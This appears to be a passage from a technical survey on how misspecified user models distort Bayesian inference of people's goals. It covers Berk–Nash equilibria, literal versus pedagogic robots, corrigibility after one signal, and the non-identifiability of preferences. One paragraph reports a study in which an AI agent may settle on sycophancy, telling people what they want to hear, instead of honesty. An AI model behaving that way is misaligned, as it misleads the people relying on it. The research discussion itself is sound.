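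The fixed-type posterior also goes wrong when the mixture is the correct model, as it did for the person who planned half of their answers. It settles on the type with the smaller KL divergence from the true mixture. QuantEcon's *Incorrect Models*, an online lecture, simulates data that come from one of two sources, chosen afresh for each draw. A learner who assumes that all the data came from a single source ends up certain of one or the other at every mixing share except 0.31, where the two divergences are equal. Close to that share, 5,000 draws were too few to determine which source the belief would settle on. With the example's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the divergences are equal when the person plans 56.5% of their answers. In the long run, the fixed-type posterior therefore treats someone who plans 55% of their answers as entirely passive and someone who plans 58% as a full-time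 planner.

#### Limits of the convergence result

Berk's result is dependable with two hand-written candidates and independent answers. Richer sets of models need extra conditions, which *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives for models with infinitely many parameters. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) shows that the posterior can также fail in ordinary problems. When standard regression models, which assume a constant level of noise, were fitted to data in which the noise varied, the posterior moved to worse and more complicated models as the sample grew. A system that generates many candidate user models could have the same problem, so a designer shouldn't assume that more data will lead to the least bad candidate.

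### Confidence between equally wrong candidates

When two candidates are equally far from the truth, the posterior moves away from 50% even though the data give no reason to prefer either.

If two candidates predict "yes" with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the user says "yes" half the time, each "yes" raises the log-odds of the 0.7 candidate by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 and each "no" lowers them by the same amount. The log-odds follow a random walk with no drift, so their typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of answers. After 100 answers it is about 8.5, which corresponds to odds of about 4,800 to 1. A split of 55 "yes" and 45 "no" is enough to produce those odds. By then, the system would assign more than 99% probability to one candidate or the other for about 62% of such users, with the two errors equally common. After only 15 answers, it would do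 so for about 12%.

Esponda and Pouzo, following an example of Berk's, show that if a coin is fair and the two candidates put the probability of heads at 0.25 and 0.75, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other, whatever the prior. A mixture of the two candidates behaves much better here, because its weight α settles at 0.5.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this problem because biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA often get posterior probabilities of 100%, sometimes for trees that contradict each other. They analysed the general case mathematically and illustrated it with a fair coin and two models, which put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. The posterior lies between 1% and 99% in only 27% of datasets after 1,000 tosses, and in fewer than 1% after a million.

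An exact tie is unlikely in practice, so their results for near-ties are more useful. They replaced the 0.4 model with one of 0.42, which is closer to the truth, so the posterior must eventually favor it. After 1,000 tosses, the worse model still had a posterior above 99% in about 15% of datasets. It gets that much support in more than 1% of datasets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. Over that range, the method is overconfident and not yet reliable. This happens only when the models err in opposite directions. When the candidates are 0.4 and 0.42, the posterior goes to 0.42 without first strongly favoring 0.4.

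That condition is a concern for designers of user models because they tend to choose contrasting candidates. For example, the passive and planning models often err in opposite directions when a person falls between them.

Yang and Zhu found the extreme behaviour whenever two models are equally wrong and their best-fitting versions make different predictions. If those versions make the same predictions, the posterior still varies from one dataset to the next, but the choice between the models matters little. In an example with a weighing scale, posteriors were extreme when the models' assumed measurement error was too small and moderate when it was too large. In a user model, setting β too high corresponds to assuming too little error.

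Their simulations of evolution come closest to the problem of learning a goal through a wrong user model. They generated DNA for four species from a known tree, letting some positions in the DNA change faster than others. They then analysed it on the assumption that all positions change at the same rate. The true tree was among the candidates, but every candidate came with the wrong account of how trees produce data. The error rates at first rose with more data:

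| Positions in the DNA | True tree given less than 1% | A wrong tree given more than 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% of datasets | 3.8% of datasets |
| 10,000 | 25.0% of datasets | 16.6% of datasets |

Adding the missing true model (a fair coin, in the simple case) removes the false certainty, so one can argue that the fault lies in leaving it out, not in Bayes' rule. Yang and Zhu take this view seriously, but they consider such extreme sensitivity to the choice of models undesirable in a method of inference. They also note that in the tree problem, the results after adding the missing model depend heavily on the prior. For user models, adding a candidate who says "yes" half the time would cover a user who answers by tossing a coin, but few other people.

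Oelrich and colleagues document the same problem in well-known applications in economics and neuroscience (*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, 2020). They note that a moderate change in the sample can easily move nearly all the probability to another model.

### When the system chooses what it sees

In these examples, the data don't depend on what the learner believes. But an interactive system uses its belief to choose the next item, and that item determines what the system can learn.

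Consider a music player that can play familiar songs or new ones and wants the listener to like as many as possible. It has two candidate models of the listener, both wrong:

| | Likes a familiar song | Likes a new song |
|---|---|---|
| "Familiar" candidate | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "New" candidate | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Real listener | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The player always picks the kind of song with the higher expected chance of a "like", so it plays familiar songs as long as the "familiar" candidate has a probability above 0.625. Suppose that probability starts at 0.9. Each "like" for a familiar song triples the odds of the "familiar" candidate, and each "dislike" halves them. The listener likes half of the familiar songs, so the odds tend to rise, and 50 likes in 100 songs multiply them by about 600 million. In about two runs out of three, the player never plays a new song, although the listener would like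 nine out of ten of them.

If the player had started with equal probabilities, it would have played new songs, and the probability of the "new" candidate would most likely have approached 1. That candidate is also wrong, but it leads to the right songs. The outcome depends on the prior and on luck with the first few songs.

Both outcomes are *Berk–Nash equilibria*, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016). In such an equilibrium, the learner's actions must be the best ones given its belief, and its belief must include only candidates with the smallest KL divergence for the data those actions produce. Esponda and Pouzo show that if the learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

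An older concept, the self-confirming equilibrium, covers learners who are wrong only about what they never observe. A learner can keep making such errors even when the true model is among its candidates. Misspecification adds errors about what the learner does observe. The music player makes both kinds of error. It predicts that the listener will like 60% of familiar songs when the listener likes 50%, and it never discovers that the listener would like 90% of new songs rather than the 30% it predicts.

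A learner that plans ahead can still get stuck on one action. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo describe a stability result for equilibria in which one action is strictly best under every belief that fits the data it produces. If the learner starts close enough to such a belief, it ends up repeating that action with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This holds even if the learner values information, because once its belief is strong enough, it sees too little benefit in experimenting. Thompson sampling would help the music player at first by occasionally playing a new song. But it plays one only when it draws the "new" candidate, and the chance of that shrinks quickly while familiar songs keep playing.

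A wrong set of candidates can also produce a belief that leads to actions whose results count against it. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10 and really sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller assumes that demand falls along a straight line, with limits on the slope and height that exclude the true line. After the seller has charged the low price for a long time, the best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price, which would bring in 100 instead of 68, so the seller raises the price. Sales at the high price then support lines that make the low price look better. The seller never settles on one price, and in the only equilibrium charges the high price one time in 36.

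#### Questions chosen to be informative

Asking informative questions may not get the system out of such traps, because it uses its own candidates to work out which questions are informative. A question on which all the candidates agree has no expected information gain, even if they are all wrong about it.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied learners that choose their own questions. They found that misspecification predicts whether these learners' inferences are biased, and that models that expected more randomness in the answers reduced the bias. This fits Yang and Zhu's finding about noise, and both results are a reason to assume a modest β when in doubt.

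Some errors do little damage. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that chooses which conversations to show to which human teachers, based on how reliable each teacher is. In a simulation, the method's performance remained stable when the researchers added random errors to the rationality parameters it used for these choices. The simulation tested only moderate errors in one type of parameter, and the errors affected only the choice of conversations and teachers. It didn't test teachers who follow a different rule altogether.

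#### Later results

Two learners can worsen each other's errors. Esponda and Pouzo report a result by Murooka and Yamamoto (2023) about players who learn from a shared outcome without seeing each other's actions. Each player assumes that the other thinks as they do. Under some technical conditions, their beliefs have no chance of staying near the truth, however small the misspecification. A system and a user who each misjudge how the other learns are in a similar position, though the theorem wasn't written for that case.

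*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies Berk–Nash equilibrium to an AI agent that can be honest or sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear). With a correct model of its environment, the agent chooses whichever earns more reward. With the paper's misspecified model, the agent is guaranteed to be honest only if the relevant probability is above 0.5 for honesty and below 0.5 for sycophancy. If the probabilities are 0.9 for honesty and 0.6 for sycophancy, honesty is clearly the better policy but is no longer guaranteed.

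A learner could also treat all its models as approximations and act more cautiously. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) extends the theory to such players. More informative feedback always narrows the range of behaviour they can get stuck in, but greater aversion to uncertainty has no consistent effect on that range.

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It considers a system that has a limited number of queries and receives misleading feedback in some situations. Such a system may be unable to tell two different goals apart, but it can overcome this if it can direct queries to those situations. Similarly, the music player could play some new songs even though its current belief favors familiar ones. If the listener liked five in a row, the odds would shift from 9 to 1 for the "familiar" candidate to nearly 8 to 1 against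 it. The player would then choose the right songs, though it would still expect the listener to dislike three new songs in ten, when the actual rate is one in ten.

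## Literal and pedagogic people: which wrong assumption costs more

A designer who can't tell which user model is right may still be able to choose the one that does less harm if wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies this choice for robots that learn a goal by watching someone act. A *literal* person acts only to do the task, while a *pedagogic* person acts partly to show the goal to an observer. They resemble the passive and planning users, except that they carry out the task themselves instead of answering questions. A literal robot assumes the person is literal and interprets every action as an attempt to do the task, while a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic and interprets every action as partly a lesson.

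In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is always fine and has to learn whether the grass is fine too. If the grass is off limits, both kinds of person keep to the pavement. If it is fine, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is fine.

If the person walks on the grass, both robots conclude that it is allowed. Suppose the person walks on the pavement instead, and each robot initially gave even odds that the grass was off limits. A literal person takes the pavement with probability 1 if the grass is off limits and 0.5 if it is allowed, so the literal robot gives "off limits" a probability of 2/3. This is too low if the person is actually pedagogic. A pedagogic person would have used the grass if it were allowed, so the pedagogic robot is certain that it is off limits, which is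 overconfident if the person is literal.

Some invented payoffs show how many points these errors lose. After watching the person, the robot can stay on the pavement for 0 points or cut across the grass, which gains 3 points if the grass is fine and loses 1 if it is off limits. When the person has used the pavement, the literal robot cuts across because its expected gain is 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 of a point, while the pedagogic robot stays on the pavement.

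| Person | Robot | Payoff if grass is fine | Payoff if grass is off limits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order, with ties possible, in any game in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. The payoff can be the reward that the robot earns or the accuracy of its inference. If U(person, robot) is the payoff of a pairing, the proof has three steps:

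1. The pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person, so U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal).
2. With a literal robot as partner, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, so U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal).
3. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

Treating a literal person as a teacher never leads to a better result than treating a teacher as literal. The two mistakes ranked in the same order in the word-search simulations by Peltola and colleagues.

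Steps 1 and 3 assume that the robot best-responds, meaning that no other robot would do better with that kind of person. In practice, this requires an accurate model of how such people act. Step 2 assumes that the person improves by switching from literal to pedagogic behaviour. They can be irrational in many ways and teach imperfectly, but the step fails if their attempts to teach confuse a literal robot.

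The ranking compares the payoffs of the pairings, not how much each wrong assumption loses. In the table, treating a teacher as literal yields 1 point when the right robot would have earned 1.5, a loss of 0.5. Treating a literal person as a teacher yields 0.75 when the right robot would have earned 1, a loss of 0.25. By this measure, wrongly assuming that a person is literal is the worse mistake, and the pedagogic robot earns more on average if more than a third of people are pedagogic.

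The proof does show that the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's. Each robot does no better with literal people than with pedagogic people, and with literal people the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one. This is a reason to prefer the literal robot when a designer has no idea how many users will try to teach. A designer with a reasonable estimate of that number would need the actual payoffs to choose between the robots.

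### A test on people trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016), which had recruited sixty participants online. Each participant moved a marker across a grid towards a yellow goal tile worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. The other tiles were orange, purple or cyan, and each colour could be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible reward functions. Stepping on a dangerous tile lost the participant 2 points. Participants played a round with each reward function.

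All participants knew which colours were safe. One group simply earned points, worth two cents each. The researchers told the other group that another person would learn from watching their moves and apply this on a different grid, and that this person's points would also count towards the demonstrator's bonus.

People in the second group visited a greater variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and sometimes looped back and forth over safe tiles. On average, they revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the group that only did the task. The two groups earned similar totals for themselves. Ho and colleagues also gave the demonstrations to a standard learning algorithm that assumes a literal person, and it recovered the reward function better from the people who were trying to teach. This supports step 2 of the proof, at least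 for this task.

Milli and Dragan gave the same demonstrations to a literal robot and a pedagogic one, each of which started with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions. The literal robot used a softmax model, in which people usually choose the move that earns the most. The pedagogic robot assumed that people maximise

task reward + κ × (increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

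where κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. Milli and Dragan scored each robot by how often the reward function it considered most probable was the true one.

As the ranking predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But contrary to the ranking, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not significant, so expecting people to teach had no detectable benefit or harm when they did.

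When Milli and Dragan simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, as step 1 requires. So real people who were trying to teach must have departed from the model in a way that mattered for inferring the goal.

The robots may also have differed in how much noise they expected. Milli and Dragan took their models and parameters from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), who had chosen values that made simulated demonstrations look broadly like people's. Their literal observer assumed the demonstrator had a β of 1/3, while the observer who expected teaching assumed a β of 1. A move that is 2 points worse than another is about half as likely at a β of 1/3 (e^(−2/3) = 0.51), but about a seventh as likely at a β of 1 (e^(−2) = 0.14). If Milli and Dragan's robots kept these settings, an odd move would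 have changed the literal robot's belief less than the other robot's, for reasons unrelated to teaching.

### People who teach some of the time

Milli and Dragan suspected that people who are trying to teach fall somewhere between the two models. They first checked which model fitted each participant better. It was the literal model for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, and the pedagogic model for 70.0% of those trying to teach. The other 30% of those trying to teach looked more like people only doing the task.

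This comparison assigns each person to a single type, as the fixed-type posterior does. When simulated people followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy was 90%, about ten percentage points lower than when they always followed it. The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

They then fitted the same kind of mixture that the word-search program uses, with α as the probability that any single move came from the pedagogic model. When they used a single α for everyone who was trying to teach, 0.5 fitted best. Surprisingly, even an α of 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than 0 or 1.

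The way likelihoods multiply can explain this. Suppose a person makes a move that has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under the pedagogic model and 0.3 under the literal model. With an α of 1, that move multiplies the likelihood of the whole demonstration by 10⁻¹⁰. With an α of 0.99, the move has a probability of about 0.003, which is 30 million times higher. The mixture lowers the probability of any other move by at most 1%, so it would take about 1,700 ordinary moves to cancel the gain. A few moves that are nearly impossible under one model are therefore enough to make both pure models fit badly, even if people follow one of them almost all the time.

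The best α also varied a lot between individuals, with some clustering towards the two ends. The pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time when Milli and Dragan simulated people who all had an α of 0.5, but 90% of the time when they gave each simulated person the α of a real participant. The literal robot's accuracy was again unaffected.

These mixtures explain only part of the result. In the simulations, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one after losing ten percentage points, but it did not do so with real people. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to "unknown unknowns", ways of departing from the model that nobody has identified. They think the better argument for a literal robot is that it seems to tolerate these departures too.

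When Milli and Dragan had the robot use the mixture as its model of the person, it inferred the reward function no more accurately than before, even though the mixture fits much better. Their test used the same α for everyone, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from learning each person's α during an interaction.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan also prove that a model that predicts behaviour better can infer goals worse. They distinguish two scores for a user model. The *predictive likelihood* is the probability the model assigns to people's responses given their goals. The *inferential likelihood* is the probability that Bayes' rule, using that model, assigns to people's true goals given only their responses.

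Their proof uses nine observations of people whose goal is A or B and whose response is x, y or z. The last two columns give the probability of each response under two rival models.

| Goal | Response | Times observed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A | y | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | y | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | z | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ for Model 1 and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ for Model 2, so Model 1's is four times as high.

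To get the inferential likelihood, start with equal probabilities for A and B. Under both models, only people with goal A respond with x and only people with goal B respond with z, so both models identify the goal with certainty in those six cases. Only the three y responses make a difference. Model 1 gives y the same probability under either goal, so it assigns each true goal a probability of 1/2, and its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3 after a y. One of the three people had goal A and two had goal B, so its inferential likelihood is

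(1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27 = 0.148

Model 2 therefore predicts worse but infers better. (The published proof has an exponent of 3 here instead of 2. With that slip, the result would be 8/81, or 0.099, and the conclusion would be reversed.)

The example works because Model 2's main error is harmless. It underestimates how often people with goal B respond with z, but a z reveals the goal no matter how common z is.

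The result also depends on a poor prior. The calculation assumes that the goals are equally common, but six of the nine people had goal B. With a prior of 2/3 on B, Model 1 scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and Model 2 scores 16/125 (0.128), so the better predictor is also better at inference. With the correct prior, no model can beat Model 1, because its probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly.

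Real user models are never perfect, though, and the claim also holds when the prior is right. Suppose that half of users want A and half want B. Users who want A say "yes" 80% of the time, and users who want B say "yes" 20% of the time. In both groups, 90% of answers are fast. One model has the right speeds but assumes that everyone says "yes" half the time. A second has the right "yes" rates but assumes that half of all answers are fast. The first model predicts responses better, giving them a geometric mean probability of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for the second. But after one response, the first model still gives the user's true goal a probability of 0.5, while the second gives it a geometric mean probability of 0.61.

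This is a problem for any system that learns which user model is correct, because Bayes' rule gives more weight to candidates that better predict responses. A candidate can gain weight by correctly predicting details that have nothing to do with what the person wants. Milli and Dragan mention that a designer could instead fit models directly for inferential likelihood. This requires people whose true goals are known, and the calculation is harder because each score depends on the model's predictions under every possible goal.

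### When people see what the system has inferred

The participants in the grid experiment gave their demonstrations without seeing how any robot interpreted them. Systems designed on the assumption that people are teaching have done much better in studies where people interact with the learner.

Several of these studies concern programs that infer a rule from examples. A literal program treats every rule that fits the examples as equally likely. A pedagogic one, which this research calls *pragmatic*, also takes into account why the person chose those examples. Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, explain the idea with three cartoon faces: one plain, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. If someone says "glasses", a literal listener considers the two faces with glasses equally likely. But a helpful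 speaker who meant the face with the hat would probably have said "hat". If speakers choose words in proportion to how well a literal listener would understand them, they say "glasses" for the face with the hat only a third of the time. They always say it for the face with only glasses, so the pragmatic listener gives the face with only glasses a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), Pu, Ellis and colleagues asked 48 people to get two robots, one literal and one pragmatic, to recreate patterns of coloured symbols on a grid. After each symbol a person placed, the robot displayed its best guess at the whole pattern. People needed fewer symbols with the pragmatic robot. Vaithilingam and colleagues had 30 people convey text patterns of zeros and ones to a program. When people could give only examples that matched the pattern, they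 succeeded 95% of the time with the pragmatic program and 51% with the literal one. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2023) reports that, in a similar task with ten times as many candidate patterns, people succeeded 93.75% of the time with a faster pragmatic method and 65.63% with a literal one.

These gaps are far larger than any in the grid experiment, and there are at least two plausible reasons. First, people who give examples to a program are only trying to communicate, so hardly any of them are literal. In the grid experiment, even the people who were trying to teach had to reach the goal and earned points on the way. Second, people who see the system's guess can adjust to how it interprets them. Pu and colleagues suggest that users quickly learn a pragmatic program's conventions. If so, the system can start with a less accurate model, because people's behavior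 moves closer to it. All these studies used small, artificial sets of patterns, so the gaps may differ in size on other tasks.

Human observers also seem to cope well when they assume that someone is teaching. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), new participants watched the grid demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. Some knew or believed that the demonstrator was trying to communicate, and others were told nothing about this. Watching someone who really was teaching multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5, and expecting to be taught multiplied them by 1.14. The two effects did not interact significantly, so there is no sign that expecting a lesson misled people when the demonstrator was only doing the task. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot, which used a rigid model of teaching, did badly in that situation.

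### A literal robot that the person can't correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that literal robots have a serious weakness of their own. In some situations, nothing a person does can stop a literal robot from pursuing the wrong goal.

They show this with a person and a robot building a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third and the robot places the fourth. The person wants either a "wide" shape or a "tall" one. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correctly placed block earns a point and each misplaced block loses one.

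A literal person who wants the wide shape always places a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. This is the same pattern as with the grass, and a block at the side plays the part of a walk on the pavement. If b is the robot's prior probability that the person wants the wide shape, a literal robot that sees a block at the side updates it to

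b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper limit on the robot's belief. It is calculated for a perfectly rational person, so a higher β can't raise it. The limit is 0.67 for a prior b of 0.5 and 0.33 for a prior of 0.2. It is below 0.5 whenever b is below 1/3.

Below that point, a person who wants the wide shape gets the tall one wherever they place their block. If they place it at the side, the robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability and places its own block on top. If they place it on top, the robot infers that they want the tall shape and places its own block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a robot *corrigible* if the person can correct it, and by this standard the literal robot is incorrigible within one step.

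Their pragmatic robot, which is pedagogic in Milli and Dragan's terms, assumes that the person anticipates a literal robot's response. Suppose the prior is 0.2 and the person expects a slightly noisy literal robot with a β of 1. That literal robot would follow a block at the side with another at the side with probability 0.34, and a block on top with another on top with probability 0.12. Someone who wants the tall shape needs the two blocks to go in different places, so they should start on top, which gives an expected 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 points, rather than at the side, which gives 2 × 0.66 = 1.32. Someone who wants the wide shape should still start at the side. Each first action therefore identifies one goal, and a pragmatic robot that accounts for this can become certain of the right goal after a single block, however low the prior was.

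#### What the result requires

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible team strategy under certain conditions:

- The best actions for different goals must not overlap once the person takes the robot's reaction into account.
- Signalling a goal must cost nothing, so that the team does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
- The person and the robot must be fully rational, in the sense that their β grows without limit.
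- The literal robot that the person imagines must be slightly noisy while the person works out which action is better.

The noise in the imagined robot's choices breaks the tie. If that robot always made its best choice, a person who wanted the tall shape would get it from either action, so they would have no reason to prefer one. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, the person's reason to signal shrinks very quickly. If the imagined robot has a β of 10 and the prior is still 0.2, starting on top is worth only 0.0025 points more than starting at the side. A person with a β of 20 would then start on top with probability 0.51, practically like a literal person. The proof avoids this difficulty because a perfectly rational person acts on any advantage, however small.

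The pragmatic robot's belief also rises more slowly when rationality is imperfect. If the imagined robot has a β of 1, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape from a prior of 0.2 to 0.42 when the person has a β of 2, and to 0.71 when they have a β of 5. The pragmatic robot would therefore still build the tall shape when the person's β is 2.

Real people might settle on the right convention without doing any of this arithmetic. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare it to a *focal point*, a solution people converge on because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting whose time nobody has specified. They test the theory by calculation in the block-building example, without participants, so the paper doesn't show whether people would find this convention natural.

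### How far the two papers conflict

Mathematically, Milli and Dragan's ranking holds in the block game, as expected, because the game has a shared payoff. The average payoffs below assume that the prior on the wide shape is 0.2, both robots make their best choice, and pedagogic people follow the convention.

| Person | Robot | Payoff if they want wide | Payoff if they want tall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
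| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

Here each wrong assumption loses 0.4 points compared with the right robot for that person. With a prior below 0.2, wrongly expecting teaching loses more points, because most people want the tall shape and half of the literal ones will seem to ask for the wide one. With a prior between 0.2 and 1/3, wrongly expecting literal behaviour loses more. Above 1/3, the two robots make the same choices.

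The averages don't show which people get the wrong shape. With the literal robot, anyone who wants the less common shape can't get it, whatever they do. With the pedagogic robot, anyone can get either shape, but a literal person who wants the common one gets the wrong one half the time because they don't know the robot treats their choice as a message. Milli and Dragan rank the pairings by how well they do on average, given how people behave, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are concerned with what a person is able to make the robot do.

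They do disagree about what to build. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots simpler so that people can teach them more easily. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do "regardless of modeling accuracy". Greater responsiveness helps someone who knows how the robot will interpret them. But their theorem assumes a person who follows the model, and the last row of the table shows how the same responsiveness affects someone who does not.

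Milli and Dragan's data are not a good test of the objection either. Their robots started with equal probabilities for all eight reward functions, so no goal began at a disadvantage. People also made many moves, and a literal robot can overcome a low prior given enough evidence. In the grass example, each walk on the pavement doubles the odds that the grass is off limits. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.2, two walks bring it to even odds, and a third raises the odds to two to one. The block game allows only one such signal before the robot acts.

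A literal robot is therefore safer when people can repeat themselves before anything important happens and the designer doesn't know whether they will try to teach. The case for a pedagogic robot is strongest when it must act after a single signal, some users have goals to which it assigns a low probability, and people can see how it interprets their signals. The studies of pragmatic programs suggest that people can learn to work with such a system, but the studies didn't test whether someone with an unlikely goal could correct it in one step.

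## How errors about the user become errors about the user's goals

A user model and a goal predict responses only together, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. Suppose a music service plays jazz and counts how often a listener presses "like". Some listeners press it whenever they enjoy a song. Others hold back, as some participants in the survey by Cen and colleagues did, because they fear getting too many similar songs. The table gives invented probabilities of a "like" for each combination of taste and habit.

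| | Presses "like" freely | Holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys jazz | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Doesn't enjoy jazz | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Suppose the four combinations start out equally probable and the listener likes 2 of the first 10 songs. The two combinations with a 0.20 probability of a like then have a posterior of 0.445 each, and nearly all the rest goes to the combination in which the listener doesn't enjoy jazz and holds back. After 100 songs and 20 likes, the two leading combinations each have a posterior of 0.5. The service has ruled out the other two but still can't tell whether the listener enjoys jazz. More songs would not help, because the two remaining combinations make identical predictions.

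The odds between them therefore depend only on the prior. If a service starts with a 90% probability that people press "like" freely, it ends with a 90% probability that this listener doesn't enjoy jazz.

To distinguish a user who doesn't enjoy jazz from one who does but holds back for fear of repetition, the service can ask for a rating and promise that it won't affect recommendations. The user who enjoys jazz then has no reason to hold back and would press "like" on a jazz song with probability 0.80, compared with 0.20 for the user who doesn't. If the odds were even before, a single "like" makes them four to one that the user enjoys jazz.

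*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for data in which people choose between two options. In its model, the log-odds of picking A over B equal the difference in value times the person's level of attention, plus a default that doesn't depend on value. If people pick A 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. With full attention, A could be better by 1 with no default, the two could be equally good with a default of 1 towards A, or B could be better by 1 with a default of 2 towards A. Using a larger model or collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not show which of these is true.

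### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. They call the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a *planner*. They prove the general result that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

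The theorem applies even if the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. The theorem also implies that, whatever the system does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

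- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and fails perfectly.

Each of these explanations needs only slightly more code than a description of the behaviour itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, since running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann call the claim that reasonable explanations are longer a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments.

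Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. Any reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour has a counterpart in which the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The counterpart produces the same behaviour with a barely longer program, so we can't even tell from simplicity whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it.

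What Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* can settle the question. These are assumptions about what people want, or how rational they are, that nobody can derive from behaviour alone. To show why they are needed, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposites. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which goal she has, but only by assuming that the parts of that reasoning mean what they appear to mean.

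The theorem allows every conceivable planner, but a designer who considers only two user models has excluded almost all of them. In the word-search game, the passive and planning models both assume that the user wants the program to find the target. The program can't infer a target without this assumption, and it can't confirm the assumption from the user's answers alone.

### When a nearly right model is good enough

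Designers can rarely hope for a perfect user model, and even a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for a system that infers the goal θ under which the observed actions are most probable. Suppose actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. Then for any user model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model, in KL divergence, for every goal and in every situation, but whose θ is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two is more than half the largest possible.

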